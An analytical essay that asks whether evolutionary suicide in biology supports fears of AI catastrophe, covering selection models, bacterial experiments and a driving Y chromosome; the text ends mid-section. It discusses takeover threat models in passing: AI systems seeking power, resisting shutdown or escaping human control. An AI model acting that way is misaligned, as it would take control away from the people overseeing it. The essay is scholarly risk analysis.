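# Does evolutionary self-destruction support worries about AI catastrophe? How natural selection differs from machine learning and market competition

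## What is the argument from evolution to AI catastrophe?

Natural selection changes a population when some variants reproduce more than others and pass on their traits. Nobody directs it. It has produced eyes, wings and human brains, but it can also favour traits that drive a population to extinction, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. People have applied evolutionary thinking to machines almost since Darwin. In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule the world, as the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich recount in *The Selfish Machine* (2025).

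The present-day version concerns the fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a lasting loss of human control over the future. Much of the dispute is about whether AI would have motives of its own. Some researchers expect AI systems to seek power or resist shutdown. Others answer that software wants nothing, so it has no reason to harm anyone. If evolution, a process without any wants, can wipe out a species, then whether AI has wants may matter less than both sides suppose.

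### The steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection has no mind and no goals.
2. It can nevertheless ruin the population on which it acts.
3. So an optimizing process (one that repeatedly moves towards whatever scores better on some measure) needs no desires to be catastrophic.
4. So AI need not have a mind to be dangerous.

Almost everyone accepts that natural selection has no mind, but many people still picture it as a helpful spirit looking after each species. *Evolution As Alien God*, a page on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, instead describes evolution as a "tremendously powerful, unbelievably stupid" god that put the retina in backwards and lets elephants starve once their last teeth wear out.

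Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *Evolving to Extinction* (2007) that natural selection can ruin a population. In his example, some male mice carry a variant of the male sex chromosome that makes all their offspring male, and every son inherits it. The variant leaves twice as many copies of itself as the ordinary chromosome does, so it can keep spreading even as females become scarce. If it took over a single interbreeding population, that population would die out.

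The third step generalizes from natural selection to optimizing processes in general. The claim is only that desires are unnecessary, so one real case is enough to support it.

In the argument from evolution, training or market competition would shape AI systems much as natural selection, a mindless optimizer, shapes organisms. But the argument also needs the premise that the products of such a process can do harm without having minds, which doesn't follow from the process itself being mindless. Biology supplies this premise. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that, without intending anything, takes over an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat both. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, makes the same point about deception, noting that a moth can carry deceptive markings on its wings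 without consciously intending to deceive.

### Who has drawn the inference

Yudkowsky's 2007 post contains the first two steps and never mentions AI, so anyone who cites it as an argument about AI has to add the last two. The post applies the idea to human inaction. Bystanders help less often when others are present, and Yudkowsky speculates that our ancestors may have gone through a genetic arms race to be the last to step forward. He then warns that humanity faces several extinction-level threats and that few people are acting on them.

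Kristian Rönn, an entrepreneur formerly affiliated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, connects self-extinction with AI. His book *The Darwinian Trap* (2024) describes what he calls Darwinian demons, selection pressures that drive short-sighted behaviour with widespread bad consequences. In one part of a summary of the book, *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, he uses the phrase "evolutionary suicide" and lists uncontrolled AI development among the present threats to life. In another part, *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, China and the United States race towards superintelligence because neither can risk dropping out. AI might then help them to invent doomsday weapons, which Rönn says could happen before any AI takeover. His argument depends on the choices of chief executives, generals and politicians, who have desires, so it gives little support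 to the claim that AI could be dangerous without a mind.

Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, comes closest to that claim. He calls an AI "selfish" if its behaviour spreads its own information at others' expense, whether or not it intends anything. But he concludes that selection will favour AIs over humans, which is a different worry from a population destroying itself. The four-step argument is therefore a reconstruction from these writers' ideas, and it does not appear in this form in any of the works described here.

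### Three readings

People can take quite different conclusions from the same four steps:

- **Existence proof:** evolution shows that mindlessness is no safeguard.
- **Same mechanism:** AI development works by the process that ruins biological populations.
- **Likelihood:** catastrophe from AI is probable.

The existence proof can hold even if the other two fail. For example, a bridge that fell without sabotage disproves the claim that only sabotage brings bridges down, but it doesn't show that the bridge in the next town has the same design, much less that it will fall.

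The existence proof requires only one well-documented case of a mindless optimizing process wrecking what it acts on. It does not depend on evidence about AI, and it does not provide an estimate of risk.

Evolutionary self-destruction is more instructive than an asteroid strike, which is also mindless and destructive, because each generation can be better adapted than the last, by the only measure that selection applies, while the population moves towards collapse. People take rising scores as a sign that a technology is going well, and the biological case shows that this inference can fail.

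### The view that AI is safe because it did not evolve

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun draw the opposite lesson from evolution. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and point out that this ability does not supply the goal. Natural selection gave animals their goal by building in a survival instinct. Our ancestors were violent, social primates, and intelligence also helped them to dominate others, so people now assume that intelligence and dominance go together. AI systems never went through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun argue that they have no survival instinct and that their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

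Zador and LeCun draw their supporting evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over access to females. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Evidence from a few species cannot establish how an artificial system would behave, but it does show that intelligence need not come with a desire to dominate.

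Zador and LeCun's article is a good answer to the fear that AI will decide to take over, but it does not answer the existence proof, which does not assume that the AI wants anything. They could reply that a system without a survival instinct will not resist correction, whereas no one is watching a population of mice, ready to intervene. This is a substantial point, but safety would then depend on people noticing the problem and acting, as well as on the AI's lack of drives.

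Zador and LeCun also make a biological slip when they write that intelligence emerged because it improved the "survival and propagation of the species", a misconception Yudkowsky wrote his post to correct. The slip matters because the second step of the argument would be much harder to defend if selection did work for the good of the species.

Boudry and Friederich describe two other replies to Zador and LeCun. The first is instrumental convergence, the idea that staying in operation and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system may pursue them even if it never evolved. The second disputes the factual premise, arguing that AI systems do undergo selection or soon will.

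### Does AI development work by the same mechanism?

To judge whether AI undergoes selection, writers on both sides use three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin published in 1970. Boudry and Friederich quote them:

- **Variation:** individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- **Differential fitness:** different variants survive and reproduce at different rates. (Fitness is the rate at which a variant leaves copies or offspring in a given environment.)
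- **Heredity:** fitness passes from parents to offspring, at least in part.

Rönn illustrates them with mice. Mice vary in colour, predators catch fewer of the brown ones, and brown mice have brown pups. The next generation is browner, although no mouse changed colour.

The conditions mention neither DNA nor minds, and they say nothing about the welfare of the population. Hendrycks connects them to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average value of a trait changes. When offspring copy their parents exactly, it reduces to

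$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is the trait, $w$ is the number of offspring an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. Covariance measures how much the two rise together. Suppose that 50 individuals of type A leave an average of 0.9 offspring each, and 50 of type B leave 0.6. The next generation has 45 of A and 30 of B. Type A has grown from 50% to 60% of the population, which matches the change of 0.1 that the formula gives when $z$ is 1 for A and 0 for B. But the population has shrunk from 100 to 75. Selection favors A despite this decline because the formula compares variants with one another, regardless of whether the total rises or falls.

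Gradient descent is the standard method of training AI models. A model contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training scores its outputs with another number, the loss, which measures how far they are from what the designers count as good. Gradient descent works out the direction in which a small change to the parameters would reduce the loss fastest, takes a step that way, and repeats. For a single parameter $\theta$, loss $L$ and step size $\eta$:

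$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \frac{dL}{d\theta}$$

A model might predict taxi fares by multiplying distance by $\theta$, which starts at 5 when the true rate is 3 per kilometre. For a one-kilometre trip, the loss is $(\theta - 3)^2 = 4$ and its slope is 4. Lowering $\theta$ by 0.1 times the slope moves it to 4.6 and reduces the loss to 2.56.

Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, writes in *AI is found, not designed* that selection is "basically the same process as gradient descent". She explains that both are local searches, which improve by small steps, and that training finishes at a minimum, where every available step would make performance worse. The two are similar in this respect, but local search alone does not satisfy Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because ordinary gradient descent adjusts one model and has no population of rivals in which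 a variant could spread.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use evolution for a separate argument, that training will give AI systems unpredictable drives, much as selection gave squirrels an urge to hoard nuts but no aim of spreading their genes. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise that argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, but one of their objections applies equally to Elmore's comparison. Selection can shape behaviour only through the genome, which holds none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour, so it gives designers much finer control.

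Training is one process that might play the role of natural selection. Competition between developers is another, as companies release different systems, customers adopt some of them, and rivals imitate the ones that sell. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies Lewontin's conditions to this competition. Selection could also act on AI systems that copied themselves or built successors, if some lines outlasted others. Much would then depend on who controls the copying. Boudry's article for Quillette, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), reports that Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which they do not.

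Meeting Lewontin's conditions would not show that any of these processes leads to catastrophe. Every living species meets them, including those that have lasted for millions of years, and so does a herd of dairy cows. Boudry and Friederich add that the conditions can be met to different degrees. AI is an atypical case of Darwinian evolution because developers borrow from one another across lineages and redesign systems in large leaps, with some foresight of the results. Defenders of the same-mechanism reading must show that AI has the particular features that make selection ruinous in some populations but not in others.

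### Is catastrophe likely?

A forecast also requires knowing how strong the destructive pressure is, how often such pressures end in collapse, and whether anything would interrupt them. Biology is a poor guide to how often they end in collapse, because observers exist only where life has survived. Rönn illustrates this with a thought experiment in his essay on the fragility of life. Ten billion sealed rooms each hold an ecosystem, and a "kamikaze gene" that exhausts all resources keeps appearing. If it kills one in six of the remaining rooms every generation, about one room is left after 126 generations, since $10^{10} \times (5/6)^{126} \approx 1$. Its inhabitants would conclude from their own history that life is robust.

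The same reasoning applies to the whole history of life on Earth. It makes past survival weaker evidence that life is robust, but it provides no evidence that self-destruction is common. Rönn says he does not know whether life is fragile in this way. In a comment under the essay, he says one of the strongest objections is that life may be too diverse for any one kamikaze mutant to kill all of it.

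Barnett and colleagues reject the forecast on other grounds. They expect AI to pass through a long middle stage, in which systems are hard to control in some circumstances but far too weak to take over the world, and they expect people to find and fix problems during it. They cite the models from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which became much more compliant as OpenAI released them, observed failures and fixed those failures. This is a serious objection to applying any extinction rate from biology to AI, because in biology nobody fixes the problems. But OpenAI was correcting faults in its own products, which it had commercial reasons to do, so its record is much weaker evidence that people will fix harms that no single developer gains by correcting.

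## How can natural selection drive a population to extinction?

Evolutionary suicide occurs when a population's own adaptation makes it extinct. It begins with a harm that no individual gains by avoiding. Darwin thought this impossible, writing in 1859 that selection "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself". In *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*, Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013) quote the line as a belief that biologists have long abandoned.

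The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane explained in 1932 why such a belief is wrong. In a rare and scattered species, selection makes organisms better at coping with their surroundings. Once the species becomes dense, its members compete with one another, and a trait can spread because it takes something from the neighbours. For example, a slightly taller plant gets more light by shading the plants around it, so its descendants spread. Eventually all the plants are tall and the advantage is gone, but each still has to grow a long stem, and the field gets no more sunlight than before.

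Tall plants waste resources, but they usually survive. Selection can drive a population to extinction when traits that give individuals an advantage also damage something the whole population needs to survive.

### From a rare mutant to collapse

The process has five steps.

1. A population of similar individuals settles at a steady size, at which births balance deaths.
2. A mutant appears that contributes slightly less to a shared base, or takes slightly more from it. One mutant hardly changes the base, so it enjoys nearly the same conditions as its neighbours at a lower cost, and it reproduces faster than they do.
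3. Its descendants replace the original type.
4. Now everybody contributes less. The base shrinks, the population shrinks with it, and the new type's growth rate falls back to zero.
5. Another mutant appears that contributes even less, and the cycle repeats until the population cannot sustain itself at any size.

Whether a mutant can take the second step depends on its invasion fitness, the long-term growth rate of a rare variant in the environment that the established type has created. If this rate is positive, the mutant can spread. The mathematician Mats Gyllenberg points out that an individual's environment includes the other members of its species, which is why a change that helps the individual can be disastrous for the species. A variant's success is frequency-dependent when it depends on which other variants are present and how common they are. For example, a mutant that contributes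 little may thrive when its neighbours contribute more, but die out when most of them are like it.

Selection depends only on how well the mutant does relative to the individuals living alongside it. A designer could compare the population before the change with the population after it, but selection involves no such comparison.

### A worked example

The following model is purely an illustration, with convenient numbers, and does not describe any real species. Suppose that bacteria release an enzyme that digests food for everyone nearby. An individual contributes an amount $x$ of enzyme, the average contribution is $X$, and the density of the population is $N$. The individual's line grows at the rate

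$$g = 2XN - N^2 - 0.5 - 0.5x$$

The term $2XN$ is the benefit from the shared enzyme, which rises with both the average contribution and the number of contributors. Crowding subtracts $N^2$, ordinary mortality subtracts 0.5, and the individual's own enzyme production subtracts $0.5x$. In a large population, one individual has almost no effect on $X$, so its own $x$ affects it only through the $0.5x$ term.

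When all individuals are alike, $x = X$. The population stops changing when $g = 0$, and the stable density is

$$N = X + \sqrt{X^2 - 0.5X - 0.5}$$

The equation has another solution, with a minus sign before the root, which gives a lower density. Below that density, there are too few contributors to sustain one another, and the population shrinks to zero. Biologists call this dependence on other members of the population an Allee effect.

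| Contribution of every individual | Stable density | Density below which the population dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.58 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | none | dies out from any density |

In a population where everyone contributes 2, a mutant that contributes 1.9 gets the same benefit and suffers the same crowding, but it gives up less growth to contribute, so its growth rate is 0.05 higher than the others'. The gap stays at 0.05 however common the mutant becomes, and the mutant's share rises from 1% to 99% in about 184 units of time. By then the density has fallen from 3.58 towards 3.37, and the mutant's descendants are only replacing themselves, because almost no one who contributes 2 is left to outcompete.

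A mutant that contributes 1.8 then has the same advantage of 0.05, and so does each later mutant that contributes 0.1 less than its neighbours. But each step lowers the stable density by more than the last. The step from 2 to 1.9 lowers it by 0.21, and the step from 1.1 to 1 lowers it by 0.5. At a contribution of 1, the stable density equals the fatal density.

A mutant contributing 0.9 can still invade at this point, growing at a rate of 0.05 while rare. But as it spreads, the average contribution falls below 1, and the only remaining equilibrium is $N = 0$. A population of only these mutants would shrink at a rate of at least 0.14 at every density. During the collapse, low contributors die out more slowly than high contributors, so selection keeps favouring them until extinction.

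*A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation reveals how microbial adaptation influences soil decomposition* describes a model with much the same structure, in which soil microbes divide their resources between growing and making enzymes that break down organic matter. In a single isolated site with a large population, selection favours making less enzyme, whatever the values of the model's other parameters, until production falls to the level at which the microbes die out.

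### Why the final drop is usually sudden

In the worked example, the population falls from a density of 1 to zero without a long period of near-extinction. Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, showed that in a wide class of deterministic models, which leave out chance, evolutionary suicide requires such a sudden drop to extinction.

Selection does not drive a population to extinction if the stable density falls smoothly to zero as a trait changes. Suppose the density falls to 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.001, and reaches zero at a boundary. Near the boundary, a mutant from the far side would live in a nearly empty habitat, with almost no one to exploit. Types on the far side are, by definition, those that cannot sustain themselves, so the mutant dies out. A mutant further from the boundary on the safe side can still grow, so selection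 moves the population back to safety. *Evolutionary suicide and evolution of dispersal in structured metapopulations* (Gyllenberg, Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2002) calls such a boundary "evolutionarily repelling".

A sudden drop removes this protection because the population is still fairly large when it reaches the edge. In the worked example, individuals contributing 1 still have a density of 1, which is enough to support a mutant contributing 0.9 that could never support itself. The mutant spreads by using up the residents' contributions, and the population then has no stable density.

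Extinction requires both a cliff edge and selection that pushes the population towards it. If individuals gained more from their own contributions than they lost by making them, the same population would evolve away from the edge. Gyllenberg and Parvinen also found that a mutant's fitness must depend directly on the trait of the established type, as well as on the environmental variable through which individuals affect one another. The worked example meets this condition because a mutant's growth depends on its neighbours' contribution $X$ as well as on their density $N$.

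The result has at least one important exception. *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation* (Boldin and Kisdi, 2016) points out that the proof assumes invasion fitness is defined when the population is zero. That assumption fails in some models of disease. People and animals seek out mates even when few are left, so a sexually transmitted pathogen can keep spreading as its hosts disappear. Its spread depends on the fraction of hosts already infected, and in an extinct population that fraction is zero divided by zero. In such models, a pathogen can evolve in a way that makes the number of hosts decline smoothly to zero, which also kills the pathogen.

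Boldin and Kisdi found that the pathogen can drive its hosts to extinction by becoming either more or less deadly. In one numerical example, its virulence (the extra death rate it causes in infected hosts) evolves upwards, and the hosts die out once it passes 1.18. In another, virulence evolves downwards, and the hosts die out once it falls below 6. Milder strains leave infected hosts alive for longer, so the infection becomes more common. Infected hosts have fewer young, so births no longer make up for deaths. But in the same model, a pathogen that starts out mild settles at a virulence of about 1, and the hosts survive.

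The models differ on whether the population has to collapse suddenly or can shrink gradually to zero, but in both cases it can persist only on one side of a critical trait value. Boldin and Kisdi accept that real contact rates cannot remain constant down to the last few hosts, and that chance would probably wipe out such a small population.

### Over-harvesting and timid prey

Parvinen and Dieckmann studied a population of consumers that live on a resource, such as animals grazing on a plant. A mutant with harvesting intensity $s'$ grows at the rate

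$$r = e s' N - m - \tilde{m} C$$

Here $N$ is the density of the resource, $C$ is the density of consumers, $e$ measures how efficiently they turn food into offspring, $m$ is their natural death rate, and $\tilde{m}$ is the strength of direct competition between them. A mutant faces the same $N$ and $C$ as its neighbours, so it grows faster than they do whenever it harvests more. The resource has an Allee effect, so it cannot recover once it becomes too sparse. Harvesting therefore intensifies until the resource collapses and the consumers die out.

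With all other parameters the same, the collapse came at a harvesting intensity of about 4.28 under strong direct competition ($\tilde{m} = 6$) and about 0.224 without it. Competition limited the number of harvesters, so the resource could withstand harvesting about 19 times as intense, but it did not remove the incentive to harvest more. Before the collapse, both densities declined steadily with competition but began to swing up and down without it, so the warning signs would differ.

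Evolutionary suicide closely resembles over-fishing. Parvinen and Dieckmann compare it to the tragedy of the commons, the biologist Garrett Hardin's name for a situation in which each user of a shared resource gains by taking more, but together they ruin it and all end up worse off.

But their paper also describes a population that destroys itself without any separate resource to deplete. Selection favours a higher growth rate. As the rate rises, the population overshoots and crashes from one generation to the next, first in regular cycles and then chaotically. When the growth rate passes about 19.63, the crashes take the population below the minimum density it needs to recover.

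Parvinen and Dieckmann use this model to show that self-extinction does not require frequency-dependent selection in the strict sense. They call selection frequency-dependent only if one variant's *advantage over another* changes with conditions in the population, and in their growth-rate model the ratio between two variants' growth never changes. Selection in the worked example is also frequency-independent by this definition because the gap is always 0.05, although each individual's growth depends on what the others contribute. What the population needs to survive can change even if the ranking of variants stays the same.

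Excessive caution can drive a population to extinction, just as over-harvesting can. In the earliest model of evolutionary suicide, which Matsuda and Abrams published in 1994, a prey animal that spends less time looking for food has fewer young but is more likely to escape predators. Vitale and Kisdi explain in *Evolutionary suicide of prey* how this can lead to extinction. Predators don't hunt while they are eating and digesting a catch. When the prey become more cautious, predators catch fewer of them and spend more time hunting, which makes looking for food more dangerous and favours still more caution. Births fall, the number of hungry predators per prey animal rises, and the prey population eventually crashes.

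Vitale and Kisdi stress that the result depends on the predators having other food. If the predators ate only this prey, timid mutants would still arise and spread, but predator numbers would fall as the prey became scarce. In Matsuda and Abrams's model, this reduces the danger enough that the prey does not evolve to extinction.

### Genes that cheat in inheritance

In all these models, individuals compete with each other. Genes within one individual can also compete, by getting into more than their usual half of its offspring. The male mice in Yudkowsky's example carry such a gene on their Y chromosome, which geneticists call a driving Y. The evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the consequences of a driving Y in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (1967).

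In mammals, each sperm carries either an X chromosome, which produces a daughter, or a Y chromosome, which produces a son. A driving Y disables the X-bearing sperm, so its carriers have only sons.

A driving Y can destroy a population quickly. Suppose that each female mates with one randomly chosen male and leaves two surviving offspring. An ordinary male then has one son and one daughter on average, while a male with the driving Y has two sons, so the ratio of driving males to ordinary males doubles every generation. Only ordinary males have daughters, so the number of females is multiplied each generation by the fraction of males that are ordinary.

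In a hypothetical population that starts with 1,000 females, 1,000 ordinary males and a single male with the driving Y, almost nothing seems to happen for several generations. After ten generations, driving males slightly outnumber ordinary ones and 412 females remain. The number of females then falls to about 204, 67, 13 and 1 over the next four generations, and to zero in the fifteenth.

Larger families would delay the decline but not prevent it. For instance, if each female left four surviving offspring, the number of females would start to fall once more than half of the males carried the driving Y.

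A mutation elsewhere in the genome can stop the driving Y. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so when females are scarce, an average female has more offspring than an average male. A gene on another chromosome therefore leaves more copies when daughters inherit it, so a mutation there that disables the driving Y can spread. But it can save the population only if it appears early enough.

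### Four conditions for self-destruction

These cases have four conditions in common.

1. There are competing variants. Individuals, or genes within them, differ in ways that their descendants inherit, and some spread faster than others.
2. A private gain damages a shared base. The variant keeps the whole gain but bears only a small part of the damage. The base may be an enzyme, a food supply, or the females in the population.
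3. There is a threshold of collapse, beyond which the population can no longer persist.
4. Nothing corrects the process in time.

This summary of what the models share is looser than Gyllenberg and Parvinen's mathematical conditions. It is useful because removing any one of the four features changes the outcome. Without variation, a population contributing 2 in the worked example would stay at a density of 3.58. Without damage to a shared base, selection would produce ordinary adaptation. Tall plants have competing variants and a wasteful contest for light, but they never reach a threshold as long as the burden of growing a stem levels off while the plants can still survive.

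The fourth condition covers several kinds of correction. Exaggerating the trait further may stop benefiting the individual, as when very intense harvesting takes more energy than it brings in. The environment may change in response, as when a specialist predator declines because its prey has become scarce. Or a rival variant may arise that benefits by stopping the damage, like the suppressor of the driving Y. To prevent extinction, any of these corrections has to take effect before the population crosses the threshold.

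### Cheating bacteria

Biologists have observed a version of this in laboratory populations of *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium whose cells cooperate when food runs out. The cells gather into mounds called fruiting bodies, where some become tough spores that can survive starvation while many others die. A mutant that contributes little to this effort but forms more than its share of the spores is called a cheater.

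Such mutants are easy to obtain. In *Loss of social behaviors by Myxococcus xanthus during evolution in an unstructured habitat*, Velicer, Kroos and Lenski (1998) kept 12 populations for 1,000 generations in conditions where the bacteria did not need their social behaviours, and these behaviours decayed. When the same researchers later mixed some of the resulting strains with cooperative bacteria, several strains that were poor at making fruiting bodies on their own were successful cheaters.

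In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, Fiegna and Velicer (2003) then followed mixtures of cheaters and normal bacteria over several rounds. In each round, they starved the bacteria to make them form spores, let the spores germinate, and fed the survivors so they could grow before the next round. They counted both types after each period of starvation and growth.

The outcome depended on the strain of cheater. Some strains persisted at high frequency with little effect on the total population, while others persisted after causing a severe crash. Some died out while the normal bacteria survived. In some mixtures, the whole population went extinct because the cheaters had become so common that too few cooperators were left to produce the spores that both types depended on.

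This is the closest thing to a direct demonstration of evolutionary suicide. The researchers chose which cheaters to put in and imposed the cycles of starvation, and no bacteria could arrive from outside to restore the population. But the cheaters increased because they left more spores than their neighbours, not because anyone selected them each round, and their increase killed the population. One real case is enough to show that such collapses can happen, so the experiment is good evidence for that, but it is weak evidence about how often they happen. Even among strains in the same laboratory, extinction was only one of several outcomes.

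In a follow-up experiment, however, a line of cheaters that could not make spores effectively by itself regained the ability through a single mutation (Fiegna, Yu, Kadam and Velicer, *Evolution of an obligate social cheater to a superior cooperator*, 2006). The new strain outcompeted both the cheater it came from and the original cooperator, and the cheater could no longer exploit it.

Natural selection had therefore repaired the damage that cheating had done. But the population was rescued only because the right mutation arose while some bacteria were still alive. Some of the mixtures in 2003 had died out without such a rescue.

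Cooperators can also evolve to suppress cheaters, as two biologists at Indiana University Bloomington found in *Myxococcus* bacteria (*'Policing' Stops Cheaters from Dominating Groups of Cooperative Bacteria*, Infection Control Today, 2011). In other experiments, Schaal, Manhes and Velicer found that the amount of food the strains had received beforehand affected whether any cheating occurred. A mutant that cheats successfully under one set of conditions may have no advantage under another, so a population whose conditions vary may never face steady selection in one direction for long enough to go extinct.

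### Bacteria that acidify their surroundings

Populations can also destroy themselves without evolving, and more quickly. In *Ecological suicide in microbes*, Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018) grew *Paenibacillus*, another soil bacterium, in a medium containing 1% glucose. As the bacteria grew, they released acids that lowered the pH from neutral to about 4, which is too acidic for them to survive. They switched abruptly from growing to dying, and after 24 hours the researchers found no viable cells.

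To check that the acid was responsible, they added phosphate buffer, which resists changes in pH. The population died with 10 millimolar buffer and survived with 100 millimolar. At 26 millimolar, cultures that started dense produced enough acid to kill themselves, while those that started sparse grew and survived.

The bacteria were therefore better off when something slowed their growth. Less glucose saved the population, and so did moderate amounts of salt, alcohol or the antibiotic kanamycin, even though all three harm bacteria and large amounts killed them directly.

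Ratzke and colleagues also tried to find out how widespread the effect is. They grew 119 strains of soil bacteria, picked out those that changed the pH most strongly, and reported results for 21. Five of these died with little buffer and grew with more, and another four grew more slowly with little buffer. Five in 21 can't be taken as the rate of self-destruction among soil bacteria in general, because the researchers tested only the strains most likely to destroy themselves, in a medium with plenty of sugar. Still, finding five such strains among the original 119 shows that *Paenibacillus* is not an isolated case.

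This is *ecological* suicide. The population died because the bacteria changed their environment, and no variant had to replace another. A flask of genetically identical cells would behave the same way. The experiment is good evidence that organisms can ruin an environment they share and cross a fatal threshold while they appear to flourish, but it does not show that selection drove them to do so.

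Selection may have produced the ability to commit ecological suicide at an earlier stage. Ratzke and colleagues speculate that a bacterium that uses glucose quickly gains an advantage over slower neighbours, even if fast use eventually poisons them all. Ecological suicide would then be the end product of evolutionary suicide. To test this, researchers would need to mix fast and slow users of glucose and show that the fast ones took over and that the population died only afterwards.

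### How common is evolutionary suicide?

*Eco-evolutionary feedbacks, adaptive dynamics and evolutionary rescue theory* (Ferriere and Legendre, 2013) describes evolutionary suicide as a common result in the branch of theory that models successive mutants invading a population. The population may decline a little each time a mutant type replaces the existing one, or a single replacement may destroy it.

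There is much less evidence from living populations. According to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, a study of predators whose diet changes as they grow, evolutionary suicide appears in a variety of ecological models but has received little attention from researchers who work with real organisms. The paper gives only two empirical references, one of which is Fiegna and Velicer's study of bacteria.

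The models may exaggerate the risk of extinction, because the modeller chooses how a trait affects survival, and this choice can decide whether the population dies out. Parvinen (2016), in *Evolution by natural selection to extinction*, built a model from the behaviour of individuals finding mates, gathering food and laying eggs. Selection for better egg survival could lead to chaotic swings and evolutionary suicide. Selection for greater effort in gathering food only shrank the population until it was likely to die out by chance. Both traits enter the population equation through the same multiplying factor, so a cruder model could not have shown this difference. The worked example above is even more artificial, since what an individual loses by contributing never changes and no form of correction is possible.

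But biologists could easily miss real cases. Fossils can show that a species disappeared, but they rarely show whether its own adaptations were to blame. To identify evolutionary suicide in the wild, a researcher would have to observe a variant spreading, show that it reduced the population, and rule out changes in climate, predators and disease, all before the last individuals died. The faster the process, the less likely anyone is to see it. Parvinen and Dieckmann therefore leave open the possibility that evolutionary suicide is fairly common, and they note that the fossil record contains an enormous number of extinctions whose causes are hard to determine.

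Some traits of living species may help individuals while making extinction more likely for the species. *Approaches to Macroevolution*, a review of evolution above the level of species, gives as examples large body size in mammals, self-fertilization in plants and asexual reproduction in animals. A plant that fertilizes itself does not have to wait for a pollinator, but its descendants may have less of the genetic variety they would need if conditions changed. These cases suggest that selection can raise a species' risk of extinction over millions of years, which is a weaker claim than that it can drive a population to extinction.

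Several mechanisms could also make evolutionary suicide rare in fact as well as in the records. Kinship is one. If an individual's neighbours are mostly its relatives, a mutant that contributes less will have neighbours that also contribute less, and it will suffer from their stinginess. We can add this to the worked example by supposing that a fraction $r$ of the contributions from which an individual benefits comes from relatives that share its type. Its growth rate becomes

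$$g = 2\,[(1-r)X + rx]\,N - N^2 - 0.5 - 0.5x$$

An individual that contributes 0.1 more still loses 0.05, but now it also gains $0.2rN$. Selection favours higher contributions whenever $rN$ is greater than 0.25. If $r$ is 0.1, the density must exceed 2.5, which is the stable density when everyone contributes 1.5. A population that starts above this density evolves towards greater cooperation, while one that starts below it still goes extinct. Moderate kinship is therefore enough to save a population in good condition, but may not save one that has already declined.

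Spatial structure helps partly because it keeps relatives together. If offspring stay near their parents, cheaters are soon surrounded by other cheaters. Separate sites also limit the damage, since individuals can leave a failing site or recolonize it later. Parvinen and Dieckmann give the example of species in which males harass females so much that they reduce the number of offspring. Females may move away or evolve resistance, and either can keep the population from collapsing.

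Chance can also help preserve cooperation. In the soil-microbe model, selection always removes cooperation from a large isolated population, but in a small one a cheater may die before it can spread, and a more cooperative mutant may occasionally take over by luck. A small population is also more likely to go extinct by accident, however, so it is not always safer overall.

Finally, cheaters may become more common within every group and still become less common in the population as a whole. Suppose there are two groups of 100 individuals. In the first, 90 are cooperators, and the group grows to 200, of which 170 are cooperators. In the second, only 10 are cooperators, and the group shrinks to 80, of which 4 are cooperators. The proportion of cooperators has fallen in both groups, from 90% to 85% and from 10% to 5%. But across the two groups it has risen from 50% to 62%, because the group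 with more cooperators grew while the other shrank.

Cooperation can persist in a species as a whole, even though selection erodes it inside each group, if cooperative groups regularly start new groups and groups full of cheaters die out. This requires many groups, separate enough that one can fail without taking the others with it, and new groups must form before cheaters have spread through all the old ones. A single well-mixed population lacks this protection because there is no other group to replace it.

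## Who is the population that dies in the AI case?

In evolutionary suicide, the population that dies is the one under selection. In some of the *Myxococcus* mixtures, for example, the cheaters died along with the cooperators they exploited. In most AI catastrophe scenarios, training and competition act on AI systems or the companies that make them, but the victims are people.

A population that depends on what it destroys cannot outlast the damage. In Parvinen and Dieckmann's harvesting model, the consumers starved once they had ruined their food supply. If the victims are bystanders, their deaths don't slow the process that kills them unless it depends on them. Harm to bystanders can therefore go further than self-harm. But claims of such harm need their own evidence, because a case of selection destroying the population it acts on doesn't show that selection will destroy anyone else. Anyone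 who argues from mice to human extinction has to specify who corresponds to the mice.

### Four candidates

| What corresponds to the population | What varies | What spreads | What is damaged | Who is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model's parameters | Their values from one training step to the next | Nothing, since training adjusts a single model | The model's usefulness outside what the loss measures | No one; developers discard the model |
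| Lineages of AI models | Designs, training data and behaviour | Code and techniques that later models inherit | Computing power or customers' trust | A line of software |
| AI developers | How much each company spends on safety | Practices that rivals copy | Public trust in the industry | Companies, and bystanders if there is an accident |
| Societies that adopt AI | How much work and decision-making each organization hands over | The practice of handing it over | Human influence over institutions | The people who live in those societies |

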